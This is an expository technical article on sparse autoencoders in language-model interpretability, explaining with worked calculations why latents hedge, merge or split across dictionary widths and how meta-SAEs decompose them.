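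In general, $\tan 2\theta$ is twice the frequency with which the two concepts occur together, divided by the frequency with which the first occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues derive an equivalent quadratic equation in an earlier post about the same work and note that the clean direction is optimal only if the second concept never occurs. For the frequencies in their trained hierarchical model (0.20 alone, 0.05 together), the formula gives a ratio of 0.24, close to the quarter they found after training. If the concepts occur together in 30 per cent of inputs and the first occurs alone in 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.85, and the latent is close to an equal mixture.

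*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when two concepts always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The training objective wouldn't reward a wider dictionary for splitting such a latent, so a latent that doesn't split may still represent more than one concept.

Squaring the error is an important part of the incentive because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones. If the loss used plain distance, the clean direction in the worked example would still have an error of 0.100, but the blend would have an error of about 0.154. Chanin and colleagues tried to exploit this with snap loss, which uses squared error early in training and then switches to plain distance. It removed hedging from their one-latent models, but not from a larger synthetic model with more frequent correlated concepts,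 and it made no clear difference to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b. They concluded that hedging in real SAEs is either very large or too small to notice.

Snap loss also failed when the general concept never occurred alone. In that experiment, a parent concept occurred only if at least one of 14 child concepts did, and the parent's latent included part of every child. Many ordinary hierarchies have this structure. For example, suppose every mention of a day of the week consists of a shared direction $w_0$ plus a perpendicular direction for the particular day, and all seven days are equally common. The best tied latent for all of them is then $w_0$ plus one seventh of each day's direction. This direction is mixed, even though "day of the week" is a single concept and the latent's descendants would be subcases of it. A mixed direction therefore doesn't prove that a parent latent combined unrelated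 concepts.

Hedging also produces unequal mixtures, which matching by decoder similarity tends to miss. The blended latent in the worked example has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $w_1$ and 0.29 with $w_2$, so matching would find no split even at a threshold of 0.4.

### Concepts that never occur together

Two concepts can merge into one latent even if they never occur together. The next calculation is not from the papers cited here, but it uses the same kind of one-latent SAE. Suppose the two concepts never co-occur, each is present at strength 1 in a small fraction $p$ of inputs, and their directions have cosine $c$. They share one tied latent, and we ignore the offset and the sparsity penalty.

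If the latent points halfway between the concepts, the squared error is $(1-c)/2$ whenever either occurs, so the average error is

$$2p \cdot \frac{1-c}{2} = p(1-c)$$

If the latent follows one concept instead, it reconstructs that one perfectly. When the other occurs, it still captures the part that lies along its own direction (as long as $c$ is not negative), which leaves an average error of

$$p(1-c^2)$$

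For any $c$ between 0 and 1, $c^2$ is smaller than $c$, so merging gives the lower error. At $c = 0.5$, the error is $0.50p$ for merging and $0.75p$ for following one concept. At $c = 0$, the errors are equal. A sparsity penalty would make merging less favourable because the merged latent fires more in total, so at $c = 0$ following one concept would be better.

The same holds for larger groups. Seven mutually exclusive concepts with cosines of 0.5 between them leave an error of $3p$ if they share a latent and $4.5p$ if the latent is aligned with only one. The calculation uses only the concepts' directions and frequencies, so they could be the days of the week or seven unrelated things. If they are unrelated, the shared latent is mixed, and its firing pattern would reveal the mixture, unlike that of the hierarchical blend.

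Reconstruction favours merging concepts whose directions overlap or that occur together, even if they are unrelated in meaning. Superposition can make the directions of unrelated concepts overlap, and a recipe website might regularly use cooking terms alongside a particular style of bulleted list.

Still, some mixtures are probably much more likely than others because they reduce the error more. Gemma-2-2b's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Merging two concepts at that cosine would reduce the error by about 2 per cent of $p$, compared with 25 per cent of $p$ at a cosine of 0.5. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that overlap is strongest between concepts with similar effects on the output. If so, merging concepts that never occur together would usually produce a latent whose descendants look like subcases,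 and stranger mixtures would more likely come from concepts that do occur together.

### Hedging in a real model

No one has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an old latent carries part of a missing concept, and a new latent takes over that concept, the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added $N$ new latents and trained it on another 250 million, alongside an unextended copy as in the CSS example. For each old latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two SAEs. Their measure, the hedging degree, is

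$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert \Pi_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert \Pi_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the $N$ new decoder directions, and $\Pi_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for $N$ random directions. The subtraction removes the overlap expected from noise. They used decoder directions because absorption should change a parent's encoder and leave its decoder alone.

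With $N = 64$, Chanin and colleagues measured SAEs of widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma-2-2b. The hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below and fell as width increased, but it did not reach zero for any SAE. They also varied L0 from about 5 to 200, which affected hedging much less than width did. SAEs that impose a TopK limit across a batch of inputs showed more hedging than those with a sparsity penalty. They suggest that the penalty suppresses blends of positively correlated concepts, as it did in the toy model.

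The fall in $h$ with width does not show how much cleaner the average latent is in a wider dictionary. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by 50 per cent, but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1 per cent. Most old latents in the wide dictionary would therefore not be closely related to any new one, which lowers $h$ because it averages over all the old latents. This would happen even if each old latent contained as much of some other missing concept as a latent in the narrow dictionary does. The value of $h$ also depends on $N$, and rose until $N$ reached about 250 in their tests. Finally, $h$ ignores whether an old latent lost or gained a component of the new directions, although hedging predicts which should happen.

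The earlier post by Chanin and colleagues reports a proportion instead, which avoids one of these problems. They started with an SAE of 64 latents and added 64 at a time until it had 512, training every width on the same 600 million tokens. About 40 to 50 per cent of the change in the old latents lay in the space spanned by the newest 64, compared with about 2 per cent for 64 random directions. This share fell as the SAE grew. The overlap is good evidence that new latents draw on what old ones contained, at least in very narrow dictionaries.

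The CSS example does take the sign into account, because Chanin and colleagues chose the "rel" latent as the one that had lost the most of the new direction. Web pages also use "rel" for other kinds of links, such as icons, so the researchers interpret the pair as a general concept and one of its subcases. The toy model predicts hedging for this relation at any sparsity penalty. Some latent was bound to have lost the most, but it could have been one unrelated to CSS rather than one with the predicted relation.

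### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents for every concept can blend concepts if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on synthetic data with five concepts, with two present on average. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts. When they initialised another SAE at this correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. Four of the concepts were correlated with the fifth, and their latents acquired a component of it, positive or negative depending on the sign of the correlation.

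They also compared errors in a model with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE's latents were badly mixed, so a researcher who chose the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would choose the wrong one. They also trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the same 50 concepts. Its latents were least mixed when L0 was close to 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts present at once, but some mixing remained because it had fewer latents than concepts.

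These results seem to conflict with the small effect of L0 on the hedging degree. This may be because the hedging degree measures only what new latents take from old ones. If too low an L0 makes old latents blend concepts that already have their own latents, adding latents won't necessarily undo the blend, and the measure could miss it.

### The price of unmixed latents

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat the two limits together. They borrow the terms "rate" and "distortion" from information theory for L0 and the mean squared reconstruction error, and add a third quantity for how mixed the dictionary is. For an SAE with $n$ latents and a known list of true concept directions $w_j$, they define polysemanticity as

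$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \max_j \cos^2(d_i, w_j)\Big)$$

A latent's score is lower the more closely it matches its nearest concept. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. The blend in the worked example, which has 0.30 times as much $w_2$ as $w_1$, scores 0.084.

Their most general result is that requiring a lower $P$ at the same reconstruction error can't reduce the lowest achievable L0. Likewise, requiring a lower $P$ at the same L0 can't reduce the lowest achievable error. The proof needs no assumptions about the data, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of those can't be better than the best of the original set. The result is limited because it would hold for any property one might require of an SAE, and the increase in L0 or error could be zero.

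A more informative result needs several idealisations. The true concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent at strength 1, the SAE has no offsets, and a latent must contain the whole of a concept or none of it. In an unmixed SAE of this kind, each active latent accounts for one concept and reduces the squared error by 1. L0 and the error therefore add up to the average number of concepts present:

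$$\text{L0} + \text{error} = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

If three concepts are present on average and the SAE may use only two latents per input, the error is at least 1. A latent for $w_1 + w_2$ can reduce the error by 2 on an input that contains both concepts, while using only one active latent. Such latents are worthwhile when the concepts often occur together.

Mencattini and colleagues work out the smallest interesting case, in which an SAE has two latents for three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$. The best unmixed dictionary represents $j$ and $k$ and leaves out $i$. A possible alternative replaces the latent for $j$ with one that writes $w_i + w_j$ when both are present. The SAE then captures $i$ on those inputs but misses $j$ wherever it occurs without $i$. If both latents may fire at once, the alternative has a lower error when

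$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i)$$

that is, when $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time.

They conclude that joint occurrence drives mixing and that correlation, which Chanin and colleagues emphasised, is at best a proxy for it. The inequality allows mixing without correlation. If all three concepts are independent and each is present in 60 per cent of inputs, $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time, and the inequality favours merging. But SAEs are meant for rare concepts. If $i$ is present in 1 per cent of inputs, it would have to accompany $j$ more than half the time, over 50 times its usual rate, and the two would be strongly correlated.

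The missing offset also explains part of the disagreement. At the frequencies in Chanin and colleagues' independent case, the best tied latent without an offset would contain 0.62 times as much $w_2$ as $w_1$. Their SAE had an offset that could represent the average amount of $w_2$, and its latent stayed clean. Real SAEs usually have offsets, so correlation is probably the better guide for them. The all-or-nothing rule also leaves out the partial blends that hedging usually produces. In the worked example, it would allow only the clean latent, with an error of 0.100, or a full merger, with an error of 0.300, so it would predict no mixing.

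These results all describe the best possible SAE, which training may not find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions. In most cases, some of the concepts were in hierarchical pairs. Theory predicts that such pairs merge in a two-concept model, but no latent met the criterion for a merger of two concepts, and no SAE recovered all the concepts. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly with codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, and most concepts had no closely matching latent. Every SAE had at least as many latents as there were concepts, so the experiment doesn't test hedging in narrow dictionaries. Its criterion also counts only near-exact blends of two concepts. The experiment does show that one can't infer what a trained dictionary contains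 from the minimum of its loss.

### Measuring mixture without a list of concepts

Researchers can't compute $P$ for a language model because they don't know the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues therefore tested whether existing measures of interpretability behave as $P$ should. They took published SAEs for Gemma and found pairs in which one SAE's L0 and error were no higher than the other's, and at least one was lower. They reasoned that this SAE should be at least as mixed as the other, since it had to meet stricter limits. A measure that behaves like $P$ would never rate it as less mixed, while a random measure would do so half the time.

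None of the nine measures tested clearly passed. For TopK SAEs, a score that uses a language model to judge interpretability reversed the expected order in 89 per cent of pairs. Two measures did somewhat better than chance. Sparse probing, which tests how well individual latents detect known concepts, reversed 35 per cent of pairs, and a measure of feature splitting reversed 44 per cent. For SAEs with a ReLU encoder, only the splitting measure stayed below 50 per cent.

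These failures are weaker evidence against the measures than they appear. The theorem concerns the least mixed SAE possible within given limits, while the test compares individual trained SAEs, which may be far from that optimum. The test can also fail a measure that correctly records the effects of hedging. If two SAEs differ in width, the wider one will often reconstruct better at the same L0, and hedging predicts that it will also be less mixed. Mencattini and colleagues describe the audit as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

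Even with a list of true concepts, $P$ would not distinguish a mixture of unrelated meanings from a general concept with subcases, because its value depends on which concepts are listed. The weekday latent described above has the direction $w_0$ plus one seventh of each day's direction. Its $P$ is 0.125 if the list includes "weekday" as a separate concept, but 0.43 if the list contains only the seven days, each as a single direction that includes $w_0$. The network also might not use the listed concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can itself merge correlated features. A dictionary that merges them too may then describe the network correctly, even though it does not match the concepts that generated the data.

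## Why does a wider dictionary split a latent that holds one concept?

Wider dictionaries split latents that hold a single concept, as well as those that mix several meanings. Splitting a single concept can reduce the sparsity penalty, which increases with how much the latents fire. One latent that fits an input closely needs less firing than several broad latents that fit it together.

### Colours and shapes

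Suppose a network represents objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Each colour and each shape has a direction of length one, all six directions are at right angles, and the activation vector for a blue square is

$$x = w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{square}}$$

An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent. It then rebuilds every object exactly with two latents, each firing at strength 1, so L0 and the total firing are both 2.

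An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination instead. The decoder direction for "blue square" is the sum of the two concept directions, scaled to length one:

$$d = \frac{w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This latent alone can rebuild $x$ by firing at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct $x$ perfectly, so the dictionary of nine combinations has a lower loss at any positive $\lambda$.

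Demian Till, Anders and colleagues, and Wattenberg and Viégas each made this argument in 2024. William Dorrell, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, summarizes Till's version as the claim that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

By the usual measures, the "blue" latent has split perfectly. Three latents in the wider dictionary fire only on blue objects, and together they cover all of them. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with the parent, which just passes the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2. Yet "blue" was a single concept in the smaller dictionary, and the network still represents it as one. (Each descendant is equally similar to the latent for its shape, so it has two parents.)

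The concepts don't have to be at right angles. If their directions have cosine $c$, a combination latent fires at $\sqrt{2+2c}$, which is less than 2 unless the directions are identical. Limiting the number of active latents also favours combination latents. If only one latent may fire, the six-latent dictionary can represent the colour or the shape but not both, while the nine-latent dictionary loses nothing. If two may fire, both dictionaries reconstruct this example perfectly. But real activations probably contain more concepts than the limit allows, so a combination latent would let another latent fire for one of the remaining concepts.

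Combinations soon become too numerous to cover. Objects with four attributes, each with ten possible values, need 40 basic latents. Giving every combination its own latent would reduce the total firing per object from 4 to 2, but it would take 10,000 latents. A dictionary with little spare room would therefore add only the combinations that reduce the average total firing the most. With seven latents for the colours and shapes, it could keep the six basic ones and add "blue square". If half of all objects were blue squares, the average would fall from 2 to 1.71. Which latents split thus depends partly on what is common in the training text.

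The same arithmetic applies to subcases of one concept. In the earlier weekday example, each mention was the sum of a shared direction $w_0$ and a perpendicular direction for the day. If all these directions have length one, a dictionary with a general weekday latent and seven day latents needs a total firing of 2 on every mention. Seven latents that each include the shared direction need only 1.41 and leave the eighth latent free for another use, so the general latent disappears even though the network has a direction for it.

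### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both be stable

Dorrell generalises this by asking which sets of latents can be a local optimum, meaning that no small change to them would lower the loss. He leaves out the encoder and lets each latent take whatever non-negative activation is best for each input.

Take a latent $i$ for "dog" and a latent $j$ for "labrador", which fires only when the dog latent does. Now make a small change. Wherever the labrador latent fires, lower the dog latent's activation by $\varepsilon f_j$, and add $\varepsilon d_i$ to the labrador direction to compensate. The reconstruction stays the same, and the dog latent's average firing falls by $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f_j]$. The labrador direction is now slightly longer than one if the two directions overlap. Scaling it back to length one means that the labrador latent has to fire slightly more, by $\varepsilon\,(d_i \cdot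 d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_j]$ on average. The net saving is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 - d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_j]$$

which is positive unless the two directions are identical. A dictionary with both latents is therefore not a local optimum.

The change worked because the dog latent was active whenever the labrador latent fired. If the labrador latent sometimes fired alone, the dog latent's activation would have to go below zero there, which is not allowed. One could add a constant to the dog latent's activation on every input and let the SAE's offset cancel its effect on the reconstruction. But that constant costs extra firing everywhere, and it has to be as large as $\varepsilon$ times the strongest activation of $j$ while $i$ is off. The change then saves nothing if

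$$1 - d_i \cdot d_j \;\le\; \max_{x:\,f_i(x)=0} \frac{f_j(x)}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}$$

The opposite change, which adds some of $f_j$ to the dog latent, gives a lower limit of the same form with the minimum in place of the maximum. To cover all latents at once, Dorrell uses a convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of some points. In the notation used here, his condition for latent $i$ is

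$$\big(1 - d_i \cdot d_j\big)_{j} \;\in\; \mathrm{conv}\left\{ \left(\frac{f_j(x)}{\mathbb{E}[f_j]}\right)_{j} \;:\; f_i(x) = 0 \right\}$$

The left side lists how far the direction of latent $i$ is from the direction of each other latent. The right side collects the activation patterns that occur while latent $i$ is off, with each latent's activation divided by its mean. The list must be a weighted average of those patterns. A labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so its entry is 0 in every pattern on the right. Its entry on the left must therefore also be 0, which is true only if the labrador and dog directions are the same.

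Splitting "dog" into exclusive subcases, such as "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs", removes the problem. While the labrador latent is off, the poodle latent is sometimes off and sometimes fully on. If poodles appear in 1 per cent of inputs and always at the same strength, the poodle latent's maximum is 100 times its mean. The condition for this pair then only requires $1 - d_i \cdot d_j$ to lie between 0 and 100, which is true of any two directions. For a whole set of exclusive subcases, where $q_j$ is the fraction of inputs that contain subcase $j$ and some inputs contain none of them, Dorrell proves that the condition becomes

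$$\sum_{j \neq i} q_j\,(1 - d_i \cdot d_j) \le 1$$

This always holds if no two directions have a negative cosine, because the $q_j$ sum to less than 1. Subcases that share a "dog" direction should usually meet this condition.

The paper's related condition on the reconstruction error predicts hedging in the narrower dictionary. If that dictionary has a dog latent but none for labradors, the dog latent has to include some of the labrador direction.

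### How far splitting can go

The argument about combinations applies whenever two latents with different directions fire on an input. A new latent pointing straight at that input could rebuild it equally well with less total firing, because the sum of two vectors in different directions is shorter than their lengths added together. If latents were unlimited, the best dictionary would therefore have one for each data point. Dorrell takes this result from earlier work on dictionary learning and works out when fewer latents are enough.

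Inputs can share a latent without raising the loss if they lie on the same ray, a half-line that starts at the SAE's offset. Such inputs differ only in how strongly the latent has to fire. If the reconstruction must be perfect, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and the SAE needs one latent for each ray from that point that contains data. With a sparsity penalty, inputs close to the offset need no latent. More precisely, if the loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the total firing, adding a latent can't improve a local optimum once every reconstruction error has a length of at most $\lambda$.

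On some simple datasets, latents therefore stop splitting early. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents fired, one for each arm. A quantity that varies along a single line needs at most two latents. One is enough if the quantity is at its lowest value more than half the time. Otherwise, one latent represents high values and another represents low values. But language model activations are unlikely to lie on a few rays. Two mentions of the same weekday in different sentences usually have somewhat different activation vectors, and the loss does not depend on whether those differences are meaningful.

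This would explain why splitting could continue indefinitely, as Bricken and colleagues feared, even if the network doesn't contain ever finer concepts. But real dictionaries are far from this limit. Even the largest one Bricken and colleagues trained had only one latent for about every 61,000 activation vectors. We can therefore infer from the limit which way the objective pushes, but not which latents a real dictionary will contain.

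### A check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the convex-hull condition on a published SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He ran the SAE on 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, its training dataset, and kept the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 per cent of the tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 per cent gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation. A partial search through sets of up to 100 latents found no violations either.

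The condition can fail in practice. When he applied the same SAE to other layers of the model, 146 pairs failed at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, and none at layers 7 and 9. Pairs also failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, so it fires almost constantly on French text. English grammar latents, such as one for "as" and "like", then fire only when the foreign-word latent does, which creates a hierarchy that did not exist in the training data.

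These results agree with the claim that training avoids strictly nested latents. They support it less strongly than one might expect from 77 million pairs, because the pairwise test depends on a maximum. A single token on which the labrador latent fires strongly without the dog latent can be enough for the pair to pass, so the test could miss a hierarchy with one exception. Many failures at other layers came from a few latents that began firing almost everywhere, and 18 of the 22 failures at layer 6 involved the same latent. The test also compares latents within a single dictionary, so it does not follow any latent as it splits.

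The theory's condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may still not be optimal. The theory also describes dictionary learning with ideal activations and a penalty on total firing. A real encoder computes its activations from a weighted sum and a threshold, and may not be able to produce the ideal ones. TopK SAEs don't penalize total firing, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

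### Concepts with more than one dimension

So far, we have assumed that each concept has a single direction, but some may need several. In certain language models, the activation vectors for the days of the week or the months form a ring in calendar order. Describing a position on the ring takes two dimensions, but each SAE latent has only one direction, so each can represent only part of the ring.

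Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how the number of pieces grows. Let a concept fill $D$ dimensions, at least locally, with activation vectors of length $t$, and allow at most $k$ latents to fire for it at once. If $k$ is smaller than $D$, then reconstructing every instance with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes at least

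$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a ring with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of latents. For a concept that fills three dimensions, halving the error takes four times as many. If $k$ is at least $D$, this pressure disappears, because a few directions can reconstruct everything in combination.

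The penalty on total firing still favours more directions in that case. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if a dictionary already spans the concept's dimensions with perpendicular directions, adding almost any other direction within those dimensions lowers the loss, provided the penalty is not too large. This happens because the penalty makes every active latent fire a little too weakly. These shortfalls add up along the diagonals between the existing directions, so a latent that points along a diagonal can correct several shortfalls at once.

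A ring of radius 1 shows both effects. The following figures are a simple calculation for evenly spaced latents with non-negative activations.

| Latents on the ring | Average total firing for exact reconstruction | Largest error if only one may fire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If two latents can fire together, nearly all of the improvement comes from the first eight latents. If only one can fire, going from 16 to 32 latents still halves the largest error. The ring is the same in every row, so the number of pieces it splits into depends on the sparsity rule and the available width, not on how many concepts the ring contains.

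Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs on a synthetic circle, sphere and helix, each placed in a 64-dimensional space with 5 per cent noise. Each dictionary had 256 latents and used one of three sparsity methods: a penalty on firing, TopK, or TopK across a batch. With all three methods, individual latents specialised in small regions of each shape. The two TopK versions kept four latents active per input, more than the two or three dimensions the shapes occupy. Neither theorem predicts splitting in that case, so the proofs do not cover every cause of splitting.

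A larger experiment suggests that such concepts can also split only modestly. It used 256 synthetic concepts of 1 to 16 dimensions, with four concepts present in each input, and TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents. The table shows how many latents supplied 90 per cent of the SAE's contribution to a concept.

| Latents allowed to fire | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
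|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two for each dimension, presumably one for each end of an axis. When the number rose to 647, the SAE explained only 47 per cent of the variance of the 16-dimensional concepts, so the increase is more a sign of a dictionary failing under a tight limit than of a neat division into subcases.

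In a real model, Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents of a published SAE that responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most accounted for only 28 per cent of the selected latents' activation on those names. They compared this SAE with their own design, which groups directions that switch on and off together. Eight of its groups responded to month names, and two of them accounted for 67 per cent. The drop from 77 latents to eight groups shows how much the count depends on what a dictionary treats as a unit. The new design may still use nearly as many directions, since each group has up to eight, for a total of up to 64.

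The months may also not be one concept. Changing the activation's position on the ring changes which month names Mistral-7B predicts, which suggests that the model uses the ring. But Shi and colleagues point to a construction in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional concepts produces a similar circle. If the ring of months arises this way, latents for single months might be closer to the network's own units than the ring is. They also describe experiments on Llama-3.1-8B in which SAEs represented years with some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. These latents overlap, so they do not divide the years into exclusive subcases.

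### One binary attribute, ten latents

In the examples so far, each descendant has had a recognisable meaning. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a case in GPT-2 small where the descendants did not. The paper studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The name that occurs only once can come first or second in the opening pair, so this position attribute has just two values.

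Earlier work had shown that the model uses this information. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect the position and identity of the repeated name. Later heads copy the other name instead. Makelov and colleagues also computed a dictionary directly from labels for the two names and the position. Its directions reconstructed the relevant activations well and let the researchers change the model's answers as expected, so a simple representation of position was available.

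They then trained SAEs on the activations for these sentences, without the labels. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs spread the position attribute over at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences. These sets hardly overlapped and had no evident theme. Measured by overlap, such latents could look like clean descendants of a position latent, but no one has named the subcases they represent. The latents may still affect the model differently, but Shi and colleagues found no study that established this. The experiment compares SAE latents with a labelled attribute and does not follow a parent latent from one dictionary width to another, so it shows what a family of descendants can look like more than it shows a split happening.

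Makelov and colleagues reproduced this splitting in data that had no subcases. They drew the data from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so a dictionary with one latent per cloud would match how the data was made. They compared the best such dictionary with a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents. Shi and colleagues report that the random dictionary had the lower loss at every tested sparsity penalty up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample can't be the cause. Points within a cloud differ only by noise, but a latent that happens to point towards some of them still improves their reconstruction.

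An SAE can also use many latents for something the model barely uses. Shi and colleagues describe work by Braun and others in which the direction with the most variance, at one place in a language model, had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Training to reduce reconstruction error rewards an SAE for capturing variation, whether or not the variation matters to the rest of the network.

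### How much a split changes the odds

A split is strong evidence of a mixed parent only if latents with one concept rarely split, and the sparsity argument gives no reason to expect that. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of the latents in a small dictionary are mixed, and that a much wider dictionary splits 95 per cent of the mixed latents and 80 per cent of the others. Then 23 per cent of the latents that split would be mixed, so observing a split would raise the probability that a latent is mixed only from 20 to 23 per cent.

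Under the same assumptions, only 6 per cent of the latents that did not split would be mixed, so the absence of a split would be more informative than a split. It still would not rule out mixed meanings in a latent whose concepts always occur together.

Looking at which latents split first doesn't help much either, because the order depends on how often the cases occur as well as on how much error merging them causes each time. When two equally common cases never occur together, sharing a latent adds an average error of $p(1-c)$, as in the earlier calculation, and splitting the latent removes it. For two unrelated meanings with $c = 0$ that each appear in 0.05 per cent of inputs, the reduction is 0.0005. For two subcases of one concept with $c = 0.5$ that each appear in 0.5 per cent of inputs, it is 0.0025. If a dictionary has room for only one more latent, splitting the common concept would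 therefore reduce error five times as much as splitting the rare mixture.

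## Can the descendants be the composite latents?

If training for sparsity leads a wide dictionary to combine concepts such as "blue" and "square", the composite latents in a split may be the descendants rather than the parent. On the fine-unit reading of splitting, which Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the finest latents match the network's true units, and a small dictionary approximates several of them with one latent. On the broad-unit reading, which Demian Till defended in 2024, the network's basic units are broad, and the finer latents are combinations of them.

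### Why similar directions fit both readings

Descendants of one parent usually have similar decoder directions, which either reading can explain. Take the latents for "the" in physics and "the" in abstract algebra. On the broad-unit reading, the network might have perpendicular directions for the word and for each topic, and the two latents would be

$$d_1 = \frac{w_{\text{the}} + w_{\text{physics}}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad d_2 = \frac{w_{\text{the}} + w_{\text{algebra}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

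Both readings give the same vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, with a cosine of 0.5. On the composite reading, the cosine comes from their shared component $w_{\text{the}}$. On the fine-unit reading, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are units in their own right, and the network has placed them at this angle because they have similar effects on the next token.

The readings differ more in their predictions about rebuilding a descendant from a few other directions. If the broad units are basic, the "the" and "physics" directions together should rebuild $d_1$ exactly, and the "physics" direction should also help rebuild other latents, such as one for "of" in physics. If $d_1$ is itself a unit, the direction common to all the "the" latents should rebuild part of it, and the rest should be specific to $d_1$.

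### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues looked for such parts with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of their GPT-2 small SAE, one per latent. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. Because there were 21 times as many directions as meta-latents, it had to find components that many latents share. It explained 55.47 per cent of the variance of the directions.

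In their best-known example, a latent for Albert Einstein had meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The meta-latents of a rugby latent included ones for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland.

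To check whether such decompositions made sense more generally, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write explanations of the latents and meta-latents. For each of 1,000 latents, they then showed it the explanations of the meta-latents active on that latent and asked which of five latent explanations matched them best. One explanation was for the right latent and the other four were for random latents. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent.

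The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small, ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2's activations, particularly those of an SAE with 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in larger SAEs are often compositions of latents from smaller ones, and so are not atomic (indivisible). Later work has repeated this conclusion, including *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which infers from it that some superposition remains in the dictionary.

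### What the unexplained variance allows

A figure of 55 per cent leaves much of each direction unexplained. If the directions average roughly zero, the cosine between a typical direction and its reconstruction is about 0.74, which is an angle of 42 degrees.

It is still far more than chance would give. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 entries, and if the directions and meta-latents were all random, the best four meta-latents would explain only about 5 per cent of a direction, by a rough estimate. The decoder directions therefore share a good deal of structure, but the fine-unit reading also predicts shared structure, in the form of clusters.

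Suppose the 49,152 latents are all true units and form 2,304 clusters of about 21, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two members of a cluster. Give each cluster one meta-latent that points at its centre. The share of each latent's squared length that this meta-latent explains is

$$\frac{1 + 20 \times 0.5}{21} \approx 0.52$$

One meta-latent per direction would therefore come close to the published figure, even if each latent were otherwise unique. A small SAE trained on the activations would probably learn similar cluster centres, since it also has too few latents to represent every member. So the resemblance between meta-latents and small-SAE latents fits both readings.

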